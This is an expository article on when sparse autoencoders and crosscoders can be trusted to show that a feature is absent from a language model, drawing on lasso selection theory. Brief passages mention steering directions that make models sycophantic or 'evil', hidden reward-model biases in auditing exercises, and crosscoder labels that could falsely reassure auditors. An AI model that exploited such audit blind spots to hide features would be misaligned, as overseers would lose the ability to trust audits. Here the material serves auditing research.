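# When sparse dictionary methods can be trusted to say a feature is absent from a model

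## What it means to say that a feature is absent

Sparse dictionary methods describe the inside of a neural network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and a sparse dictionary method rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, drawn from a large stock learned from millions of such lists. Researchers mostly use these methods to find patterns in a model. For example, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports one pattern in a small chat model that appears when the user states something false, and another that appears when the user asks for harmful instructions.

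On any given input, though, nearly every pattern in the stock has a coefficient of zero, and researchers interpret the zeros too. If the false-statement pattern turns up in the chat model but not in the model that preceded it, the earlier model may have had no such concept. Or the method may have had no room for the pattern, described the same thing in other terms, or dropped it because it was faint. "Had no such concept" can also mean several things, some of which no zero could establish.

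### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Write $\mathbf{h}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the activations at one chosen layer on input $x$, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. A single number in that vector, called a neuron, is seldom easy to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated subjects, so interpretability researchers study directions in the activation space instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) adopts the working assumption that features correspond to directions, and that the activations extend further along a feature's direction when the feature is more strongly present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong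 version of this assumption, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that only some are. The evidence it reviews supports the weak version and counts against the strong one.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network with more features than that must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −½. If only red is on, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 1 for red and −½ for each of the others, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct reading. If red and green are both on, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the same procedure gives the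 right two colours at half their true strength. If all three are on equally, the vectors cancel and the activations are exactly zero, as they are when no colour is on.

The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off in trained toy networks, where a nonlinear readout suppresses interference between features when they are sparse but also shrinks the values it outputs. Whether large language models do this on a large scale is less settled than the literature sometimes suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several subjects even when there are enough neurons to represent each subject separately.

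Because of superposition, researchers can't establish that a feature is absent by checking whether a single coordinate is zero. They have to infer which of a much larger number of overlapping directions went into one vector, a problem with more unknowns than equations. It is tractable only by assuming that few features are active. Statisticians have long handled such problems with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients exactly to zero.

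### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few active units. Each unit is a latent. Latent $j$ has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, which it adds to the reconstruction when it does:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}(x) + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_j\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

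ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent's activation $f_j(x)$ is never negative. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and their number $D$ is usually much larger than $d$. In the original design, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|\mathbf{h}(x) - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|\,\Big].$$

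The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, which adds an amount proportional to each active latent's activation, scaled by $\lambda$. It includes the decoder norm $\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors, without making the activations any sparser. The L0 of an input is the number of latents active on it.

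TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input, setting the rest to zero. One advantage, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), is avoiding the penalty's shrinking effect on every positive activation.

BatchTopK, the method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can have more than $k$ active latents and a simple one can have fewer than $k$. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, and any activation below it becomes zero.

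A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it both for comparing layers of one model and for comparing models. The usual pair is a base model, which has learned to continue text, and a chat model, which is the base model after further training (fine-tuning) as an assistant. Both models read the same input. The crosscoder computes one activation $f_j(x)$ per latent from the two sets of activations together, and then rebuilds each model $m$ with that model's own decoder directions $\mathbf{d}^m_j$. In the form that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, set beside the autoencoder's, the loss is

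$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CC}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{h}^m(x) - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^m(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_j(x) \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{d}^m_j\|\,\Big].$$

The penalty computes each decoder's norm separately and adds the two. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this a key design choice because it favours latents with a substantial decoder in only one of the models. Penalising the norm of the two decoders joined into one vector does not produce such latents. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no such penalty and ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the sum of their decoder norms.

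### Three kinds of zero

The most common zero is a silent latent, meaning $f_j(x) = 0$ on some input. Minder and colleagues tuned their crosscoders to about 100 active latents per input, so the thousands of others were silent each time. Most of those zeros are surely right, since most sentences have nothing to do with most concepts. But the sparsity rule can also silence a latent whose feature is present. Under an L1 penalty, including a faint feature may increase the penalty more than it reduces reconstruction error. Under TopK, if an input contains $k + 1$ features and each has its own latent, at least one of them gets a zero no matter how strong it is. A more specific latent can also replace a general one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for words starting with S stays silent on "short" because a latent for that particular word has absorbed part of its direction.

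A researcher may also search the dictionary for a latent about, say, flattery, and find none, which differs from finding a latent whose value is zero. The dictionary may be too small. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wrote that even their largest autoencoders came nowhere near capturing everything the model represents. The latent may also be missing by chance. According to the survey, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents, so a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

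The search can also fail because it looks for one latent when the concept is spread across several. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates this, though it was run for another purpose. The researchers took three directions, derived without any dictionary, that make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behave in an "evil", "hallucinating" or "sycophantic" way. They compared each with the 131,072 decoder directions that their crosscoder had learned for Llama. The highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The dictionary did contain the information about sycophancy, but it was spread across several latents, so a search for a single latent would have missed it. When the researchers took the latents closest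 to the sycophancy direction, averaged their decoder directions for a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and added the result to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way.

The remaining kind of zero exists only in crosscoders, where a latent can activate often and have a long decoder vector in model A but one close to zero in model B. A latent's silence applies only to one input, whereas a zero decoder means that the latent contributes nothing to model B on any input. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand such latents for each model.

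### How near to zero

To sort latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoders. The score that Minder and colleagues use, which they call the relative norm difference, is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j\| - \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}_j\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{chat}}_j\|,\, \|\mathbf{d}^{\mathrm{base}}_j\|\big)}\right).$$

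The relative decoder norm equals 1 when the base decoder is zero, 0 when the chat decoder is zero, and ½ when the two are equally long. A latent counts as chat-only if this value is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. Latents with other values get no label.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use another formula, the length of one decoder divided by the sum of both lengths, and call it the relative decoder norm. That name would fit either score, but the two agree at 0, ½ and 1 and nowhere else, so a cut-off from one paper does not carry over to another without conversion:

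| Base decoder's length relative to the chat decoder's | $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ (Minder and colleagues) | Chat share of summed lengths (Jiralerspong and Bricken) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A "chat-only" latent can therefore have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that standard crosscoders almost never produce a decoder of exactly zero. In their comparison of Llama with Qwen, the 500 latents that leaned most heavily towards Llama had an average score of 0.888, which corresponds to a Qwen decoder about an eighth as long as the Llama one. To address this, they used a crosscoder that reserves a block of latents for each model and fixes the other model's decoders for that block at exactly zero. Because these zeros are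 imposed by design, they are not in themselves evidence that the other model lacks a feature, and the evidence has to come from which concepts end up in the block.

The cut-offs are conventions, and they suit some comparisons better than others. When base and chat models are compared, the scores typically fall into three clumps, so the exact cut-offs hardly matter. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two different architectures, counted scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as "shared", and found no clear clumps. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a design for detecting small changes from fine-tuning, all the latents that the method treats as non-shared score between 0.492 and 0.506, so the usual rule would classify them all as shared.

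### What a zero might show

Suppose researchers train a large dictionary on model B several times and find nothing resembling the concept. Even a null result this strong strictly describes only the dictionary, at one layer and on the text used to train it. People want to conclude something about the model, and there are at least three conclusions they might draw.

The most modest claim of absence is that the model has no linear direction for the concept at a given layer. A sparse dictionary can provide evidence about this claim because it searches only for directions.

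A stronger claim is that the model has no representation of the concept in any form. This implies that the concept has no direction, but a concept without a direction may still be represented, because a network can represent things in ways that are not single directions. The best-known example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found them at the corners of a heptagon in a plane of the model's activation space, with "very late on Monday" lying slightly towards Tuesday. No single direction represents "day of the week", although the model plainly keeps track of the day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes part of this account. It found little evidence that the arcs between the days carry meaningful intermediate states, and it favours reading the figure as seven separate spokes. On that reading, each day does have a direction and a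 dictionary could in principle find all seven, though "day of the week" in general still has none. Whether a direction is absent can therefore depend on how the concept is worded.

A third claim is that the model does not use the concept, meaning that nothing it does depends on it. A model that has no representation of a concept cannot use it, but it can represent a concept without using it, because a network can carry information that never affects its output. A model may also lack a linear direction for a concept and still compute with it in some nonlinear form. Evidence about use has to come from intervention, which means changing the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes. Fitting a dictionary to recorded activations does not provide this evidence.

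Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Finding the latent only in the fine-tuned model does not show that this model uses it, or that the original lacks representations that could steer it towards confessing.

### False positives that are false absences

The literature on crosscoders mostly discusses false absences as "false positives", which obscures the error. Researchers look for latents exclusive to one model, and they call a latent a false positive when it turns out not to be exclusive. Calling a latent exclusive to model A asserts that A has the feature and that model B lacks it, and the second assertion is the one that usually fails. In those cases both models have the feature, but the crosscoder gave B a zero for it.

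A false positive is usually, but not always, a false claim that a feature is absent. In a synthetic test with known features, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that some false positives were features both models had, which the crosscoder assigned to only one, while others were latents that matched no real feature. Only the first kind are false absences, and the researchers suggest that ordinary checks of whether a latent is interpretable might catch the second. A false-positive rate that combines the two will overstate how often a zero decoder wrongly implies that the other model lacks a feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses the term differently, counting a method as a false positive on a test model when the method fails to recover any latent there that supports causal validation, which most people would call a miss.

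Minder and colleagues use "chat-only" to describe a latent's score and "chat-specific" to describe a concept that the base model lacks. They identify two ways an L1 crosscoder can make a latent chat-only when its concept is not chat-specific. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a base decoder that was needed. In Latent Decoupling, other latents carry the same feature in the base model. Even without either fault, fine-tuning may rotate a feature's direction without creating anything new, and the survey warns that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

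### Why auditors care

People look inside a model in large part to learn what it lacks. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but, as Barez and colleagues point out, they cannot show that it lacks it. Their survey lists verifying that a capability is absent among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed.

Fine-tuned models are the natural place to look for features that are present in one model and absent from another. Lindsey and colleagues compare the task to software review, where engineers read only what changed since the last version. If fine-tuning changes little, an auditor can concentrate on a few thousand exclusive latents out of a million. Auditing without this shortcut is laborious. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes exercises in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, and some failed after tens of hours of work. But the shortcut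 depends on the crosscoder being right about which latents are absent from one of the models. The auditor won't examine anything that the crosscoder labels as shared or has no latent for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an audit should tolerate false positives, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. This is persuasive as long as the auditor treats a flag as a reason to look closer, because a false "chat-only" label then wastes some time. The label does more damage when the auditor takes it as a finding about the base model. The auditor then attributes to fine-tuning a feature that came from pretraining, and the developer looks for its cause in the wrong data.

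A false "base-only" label is worse because it can give an auditor false reassurance. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that some base-only latents in Claude 3 Sonnet represent conversations at odds with the kind Anthropic trains Claude to have. If those labels are wrong, the deployed model still has these features, but an auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that fine-tuning had removed them and stop checking for them. Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only latents and say that they left the base-only ones relatively unexplored.

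## When a zero from the lasso is correct

A sparse autoencoder's zeros are hard to analyse because it learns its dictionary and its coefficients together. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, solves an easier problem because the dictionary is known and only the coefficients have to be found. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when its zeros are correct. Even in this setting, the lasso can return zero for a coefficient whose true value is large.

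Let $\mathbf{y}$ be a vector of $n$ numbers, such as a layer's activations on one input, and suppose that

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j \mathbf{d}_j + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The $\mathbf{d}_j$ are known directions of length one, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise, and most of the true coefficients $\beta_j$ are zero. Statisticians call each $\mathbf{d}_j$ a variable. The lasso estimates the coefficients by minimising half the squared error plus an L1 penalty:

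$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{b}}\; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\mathbf{y} - \sum_j b_j \mathbf{d}_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|.$$

It "selects" a variable if the estimated coefficient is not zero.

### What a zero literally means

Write $\mathbf{r}$ for the residual, the part of $\mathbf{y}$ that the fitted coefficients leave unexplained, and take a variable whose coefficient is zero. Moving that coefficient a small distance $t$ away from zero, in whichever direction helps, lowers the error term by about $t\,|\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}|$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda t$. The move is worthwhile only if $|\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}|$ is larger than $\lambda$. For a variable that already has a nonzero coefficient, the gain and the cost must balance exactly, or a further small change would improve the total. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection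 in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, start their proofs from these optimality conditions:

$$\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r} = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j) \ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j \neq 0, \qquad |\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}| \le \lambda \ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j = 0.$$

So a zero means that the signal left unexplained by the other variables overlaps with $\mathbf{d}_j$ by at most $\lambda$. Whether we can conclude anything about $\beta_j$ from this depends on how the variables overlap with one another.

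If they are all perpendicular to one another, it is. In that case $\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}$ equals $z_j - \hat\beta_j$, where $z_j = \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{y}$ is the measured strength of the variable, and the conditions have a simple solution:

$$\hat\beta_j = \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j| - \lambda,\; 0).$$

This rule, called soft-thresholding, sets measured strengths below $\lambda$ to zero and subtracts $\lambda$ from those above it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, strengths of 0.08, 0.5 and 2 become 0, 0.4 and 1.9. Noise makes the cut-off slightly less sharp. Zhang and Huang point out that a true coefficient exactly at the threshold comes out as zero about half the time.

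The cut-off also depends on how the loss is written. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) uses the squared error without a factor of $1/2$, as does the autoencoder loss given earlier, which makes the cut-off $\lambda/2$. The same value of $\lambda$ may therefore give different cut-offs in different papers.

The loss of $\lambda$ from every surviving coefficient is called shrinkage bias. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) compares the L1 penalty with a squared penalty, which pushes each coefficient towards zero in proportion to its size. The L1 penalty pushes every nonzero coefficient equally hard, so it can set small ones to zero, but it also keeps shrinking large ones. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009), estimates of large coefficients are nearly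 unbiased only if the slope of the penalty falls to zero for large values, whereas the slope of the L1 penalty is $\lambda$ everywhere. Later variants, such as the debiased and adaptive lasso, are designed to correct this bias.

The lasso's bias doesn't make its zeros less reliable when variables are perpendicular, but it does when they overlap, because shrinking one coefficient leaves some signal unexplained. This leftover signal counts for or against including every variable that overlaps with it.

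### Two conditions for exact selection

Suppose there is no noise. Let $S$ be the set of variables whose true coefficients are nonzero, the active variables, and let $q$ be their number. Put their directions into a matrix $\mathbf{D}_S$ and the signs of their coefficients into a vector $\mathbf{s}$, and let $\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{D}_S^\top \mathbf{D}_S$ be the table of their inner products. If the lasso selects exactly these variables with the right signs, the optimality conditions leave only one possible answer:

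$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}_S = \boldsymbol\beta_S - \lambda\, \mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{s}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r} = \lambda\; \mathbf{d}_j^\top \mathbf{D}_S \mathbf{G}^{-1} \mathbf{s} \quad \text{for } j \notin S.$$

According to the equation on the left, the lasso subtracts $\lambda\,(\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{s})_j$ from each true coefficient. A coefficient keeps its sign if it is larger than this amount, and the beta-min condition requires all true coefficients to be large enough. The amount is $\lambda$ when the variables are perpendicular, but it can be many times larger when active variables overlap.

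The equation on the right concerns the inactive variables. Each can stay at zero only if its overlap with the residual is no more than $\lambda$, so the expression multiplying $\lambda$ must not exceed 1 in size. The irrepresentable condition asks for slightly more:

$$\big|\,\mathbf{d}_j^\top \mathbf{D}_S \mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{s}\,\big| < 1 \quad \text{for every } j \notin S.$$

The left-hand side is computed by regressing the inactive variable on the active ones, multiplying each regression weight by the sign of that active variable's true coefficient, and adding the results. If the active variables "represent" an inactive one too well, the sum reaches 1 and the condition fails. Neither $\lambda$ nor the size of the true coefficients appears in the formula, so adjusting the penalty or strengthening the signal cannot make a failed condition hold.

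Zhao and Yu proved that this condition is almost necessary and sufficient when the number of variables is fixed. If the sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso selects exactly the right variables with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. If the condition keeps failing, no choice of $\lambda$ achieves this. *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) had already presented the same requirement in another setting, under the name "neighbourhood stability". *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) credits the statistician Hui Zou with discovering it independently. The review *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, 2026) still gives it as the essential condition for selecting only active variables.

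Zhao and Yu illustrate the condition with three variables. The first two are uncorrelated, and the third is two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second plus one-third of something unrelated to either. Only the first two affect the outcome. If their coefficients are 2 and 3, the weights add up to 4/3 and the condition fails. The lasso then selects the third variable before either of the true ones and never drops it as the penalty decreases. If the coefficients are −2 and 3, the weights cancel to 0 and, with the right penalty, the lasso excludes the third variable. Whether the lasso makes a mistake can therefore depend on the signs of the coefficients, even when the variables are the same.

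*Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) says that the irrepresentable condition prevents false positives, while controlling false negatives also requires the beta-min condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove a separate result for each type of error in networks of related variables, where they run one lasso per variable to find its neighbours. The lasso almost surely includes a false neighbour as data accumulate if neighbourhood stability fails badly enough, and it almost surely misses a true relationship that is too weak for the amount of data.

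### How often the irrepresentable condition holds

Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied the condition. All of them did with 8 variables, one of them active. With 256 variables, 19.5% did when 32 were active, and none of the 1,000 matrices did when 64 were active. In another simulation, they ran the lasso 1,000 times on each of 100 random designs with 32 variables, 5 of them active. When the sum was below about 0.8, nearly every run had some penalty that selected exactly the active variables. When it was above about 1.3, almost no run had such a penalty.

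Zhao and Yu show that the condition is guaranteed to hold if the coherence, the largest absolute inner product between any two variables, is below $1/(2q-1)$. For $q = 100$, roughly the number of active latents that Minder and colleagues aimed for, this is 0.005. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have an absolute inner product of about 0.02, so a large dictionary will not meet the bound. The condition may still hold for a particular input, because the bound covers the worst possible arrangement of variables.

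Satisfying the condition narrowly is not much use either. In *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, Fan, Ke and Wang (2016) simulated 100 observations of 200 variables, with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. Ten variables were active, with coefficients between 2 and 5. The sum is then $10\rho/(1+9\rho)$, so the condition holds in the underlying population whenever $\rho$ is below 1. At $\rho = 0.9$, however, the sum is 0.989, and noise in 100 observations can easily erase a margin of about 1%. Fan and colleagues found that inactive variables entered the model early at high correlations and concluded that there was "little hope" of recovering the exact set.

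### An absence claim needs less than exact selection

Much of this is not a problem for someone who wants to rely on a zero, because a zero is wrong only when the lasso drops an active variable. If the lasso selects all the active variables and twenty others, it has failed at exact selection, but every zero it reports is correct.

Concluding that a feature is absent from a zero lasso coefficient depends on a property called screening. The lasso has this property if it selects every variable whose true coefficient has magnitude greater than a stated threshold $\tau$, even if it also selects others. If screening holds, a zero for variable $j$ implies that $|\beta_j| \le \tau$, but $\beta_j$ may not be exactly zero. The zero therefore gives an upper bound on the strength of the feature, which is more informative when $\tau$ is smaller.

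The example with coefficients 2 and 3 shows the difference. With no noise and all three variables scaled to length one, the optimality conditions give estimates of $2 - 3\lambda$, $3 - 3\lambda$ and $3\lambda$ for any $\lambda$ below 2/3. The false third variable is always included, so exact selection fails at every penalty. But the lasso keeps both true variables as long as their coefficients are above $3\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimates are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, so neither true variable is close to being set to zero.

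Meinshausen and Yu prove that the total distance between the estimated and true coefficients becomes small as data accumulate, under conditions that can hold even when the irrepresentable condition fails. This implies screening, because if the lasso sets a coefficient whose true size is 1 to zero, that coefficient alone contributes an error of 1. This cannot happen when the total error is less than 1.

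The paper illustrates the result with two sine waves of nearly equal frequency, each with a coefficient of 1. The lasso has to pick them out from several hundred candidates. It always includes a false frequency halfway between the two, whatever the penalty and even without noise. It also finds both true frequencies with high probability. When the noise is low and the penalty suitable, the false frequency gets a much smaller coefficient than the true ones.

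Zhang and Huang give an explicit value for $\tau$. Their main assumption, the sparse Riesz condition, is that no small group of variables comes close to being linearly dependent. More exactly, for any group of a certain size and any coefficients $\mathbf{v}$, the squared length of the combined vector lies between $c_*\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$ and $c^*\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$. For variables of length one, and if all but $q$ coefficients are exactly zero, their threshold becomes

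$$\tau = \lambda \sqrt{\frac{M q}{c_*\, c^*}}, \qquad M = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{28}{9}\,C + \frac{16}{9}\,C^2, \qquad C = \frac{c^*}{c_*}.$$

The penalty must also be large enough relative to the noise. If $c_*$ is 2/3 and $c^*$ is 4/3 for groups of $10q + 1$ variables, then $M = 14$ and $\tau$ is about $4\sqrt{q}\,\lambda$. With one active variable, $\tau$ is about four times the threshold for perpendicular variables, and with 100 it is about forty times. The factor of $\sqrt{q}$ appears because the theorem limits the combined size of all the coefficients the lasso misses, and in the worst case a single coefficient accounts for all of it. Zhang and Huang say that their constants are not sharp, so real thresholds may be much lower.

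Neither assumption implies the other, but Zhang and Huang consider theirs less restrictive in practice. In statistics, $\tau$ also usually shrinks as more data are collected. But a single activation vector has a fixed number of coordinates, so for a given penalty the threshold stays the same.

### Masking: two features that nearly cancel

Screening protects large coefficients, but they may need to be very large. Suppose two variables of length one have a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1 and −0.9, with no noise and $\lambda = 0.1$. If the variables were uncorrelated, both coefficients would be far above the threshold.

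The measured strengths are

$$\mathbf{d}_1 \cdot \mathbf{y} = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 \cdot \mathbf{y} = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0.$$

The lasso gives the first variable a coefficient of 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 and the second a coefficient of 0. The second variable's overlap with the residual is 0 − 0.9 × 0.09 = −0.081, which is below 0.1 in size, so the zero satisfies the optimality conditions. The lasso thus reports a variable with a coefficient of −0.9 as absent and shrinks the other's coefficient from 1 to 0.09.

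This happens because the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a vector only 0.44 long. The true coefficients would fit that vector exactly, but with a penalty of 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19. The lasso's solution has a penalty of 0.009 and an error term of 0.082, for a total of 0.091, less than half that of the true coefficients.

How large would the second coefficient have to be? Suppose its value is $-m$ and the lasso has selected only the first variable. The overlap of the second variable with the residual is then $-m(1 - 0.9^2) + 0.9\lambda$, and the zero survives as long as this is at least $-\lambda$. Rearranging gives

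$$m \le \frac{\lambda}{1 - 0.9} = 1.0.$$

A coefficient must therefore exceed 1.0 to be detected, compared with 0.1 when the variables are uncorrelated. Increasing the first coefficient would not help, because it does not appear in the formula.

Masking is entirely a failure of the beta-min condition. The irrepresentable condition is not involved, because both variables are active and there is no inactive variable for the lasso to exclude. Zhao and Yu also show that the irrepresentable condition holds for any two variables that are not perfectly correlated.

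The example is relevant to sparse autoencoders even though it has a negative coefficient and their latent activations are never negative. Reversing the direction of the second variable changes its coefficient to +0.9 and the correlation to −0.9, and leaves $\mathbf{y}$ unchanged. The example then describes two features that are both present, with strengths 1 and 0.9 and nearly opposite directions. A lasso restricted to non-negative coefficients still returns 0.09 and 0.

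With both coefficients positive, the smallest detectable strength next to a feature that the lasso has already selected is $\lambda/(1 + c)$, where $c$ is the inner product of the two directions:

| Inner product of the two directions | Strength needed for detection |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 10 λ |
| −0.5 | 2 λ |
| 0 | λ |
| 0.5 | 0.67 λ |
| 0.9 | 0.53 λ |

When two features are both present, the lasso can miss one if their directions point away from each other. Directions that point the same way make detection easier, because shrinking the first coefficient leaves some signal that the second can explain. An inner product of −0.9 is extreme, but the three colours in the earlier example have inner products of −0.5, so when red and green are on together, each must be twice as strong to be detected as it would if their directions were orthogonal.

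Something similar happens in real data. Hesterberg and colleagues fitted a lasso to the records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict how the disease would progress. Two of the blood measurements had a correlation of 0.90. As they relaxed the penalty, these two entered the model after most of the other variables, and then their coefficients grew rapidly in opposite directions. An analyst who used a stronger penalty would have concluded that neither mattered. But nobody knows the true coefficients, and Hesterberg and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can strongly affect the estimates for such a pair. The large opposite coefficients might be partly an artefact, in which case the zeros would be closer to the truth.

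### Substitution: one variable that stands in for two

In masking, a strong enough signal or a small enough penalty eventually reveals the missing variable. With substitution, neither helps. Let $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ be perpendicular, let the signal be $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$, and suppose that the dictionary also contains

$$\mathbf{d}_3 = \frac{\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

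The third variable, $\mathbf{d}_3$, has an inner product of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each of the other two, so the sum in the irrepresentable condition is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and the condition fails. The signal can now be written exactly in two ways. Using the true variables gives a penalty of $2\lambda$, while using $\mathbf{d}_3$ with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ gives a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The lasso therefore selects $\mathbf{d}_3$ alone, with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} - \lambda$. The residual is $\lambda\mathbf{d}_3$, and its overlap with each true variable is $0.71\lambda$. This is below the limit of $\lambda$, so the lasso sets the coefficients of both true variables to zero, which wrongly indicates that they are absent.

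This remains true as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Multiplying the signal by a thousand does not change it either, because the penalty on both descriptions grows in the same proportion. If the two strengths differ, only the weaker feature disappears completely. For the signal $3\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the lasso gives $\mathbf{d}_3$ a coefficient of 1.41, $\mathbf{d}_1$ a coefficient of 2 instead of 3, and $\mathbf{d}_2$ a coefficient of 0.

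Screening fails here because the three variables are linearly dependent, which violates the sparse Riesz condition. Meinshausen and Yu say that linear dependence also breaks their relaxed conditions. How large a true variable's coefficient must be for the lasso to keep it depends on how far $\mathbf{d}_3$ extends outside the plane of $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$. In Zhao and Yu's example, the part outside the plane has length 1/3, and the lasso keeps true variables with coefficients above $3\lambda$. If that part has length 0.1, the threshold rises to about $30\lambda$. If it has length zero, no coefficient is large enough to ensure that the lasso keeps the variable.

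A single variable can also replace more than two others. In an example from Gauraha and Parui, four active variables are uncorrelated, and a fifth variable has a correlation of ½ with each, which makes it exactly half their sum. If all four have a coefficient of 1, the penalty is $4\lambda$ for the true description and $2\lambda$ for the fifth variable alone, so the lasso sets the coefficients of all four to zero. Close substitutes can also arise by chance. Fan and Lv simulated 50 observations of 1,000 or 10,000 independent variables and found that a few unrelated variables could together closely mimic a given one. They warn that such variables may replace a true one entirely.

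It is debatable whether substitution is the lasso's fault. A method that minimized the number of active variables, with no penalty on their size, would also choose $\mathbf{d}_3$, since it would need one variable instead of two. One could also say that $\mathbf{d}_3$ is a good description, as the latent for the word "short" was in the earlier example from Barez and colleagues. That is a reasonable defence of $\mathbf{d}_3$ as a summary of the signal, but it doesn't justify interpreting the zero on $\mathbf{d}_1$ as the absence of a feature.

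### Choosing the penalty

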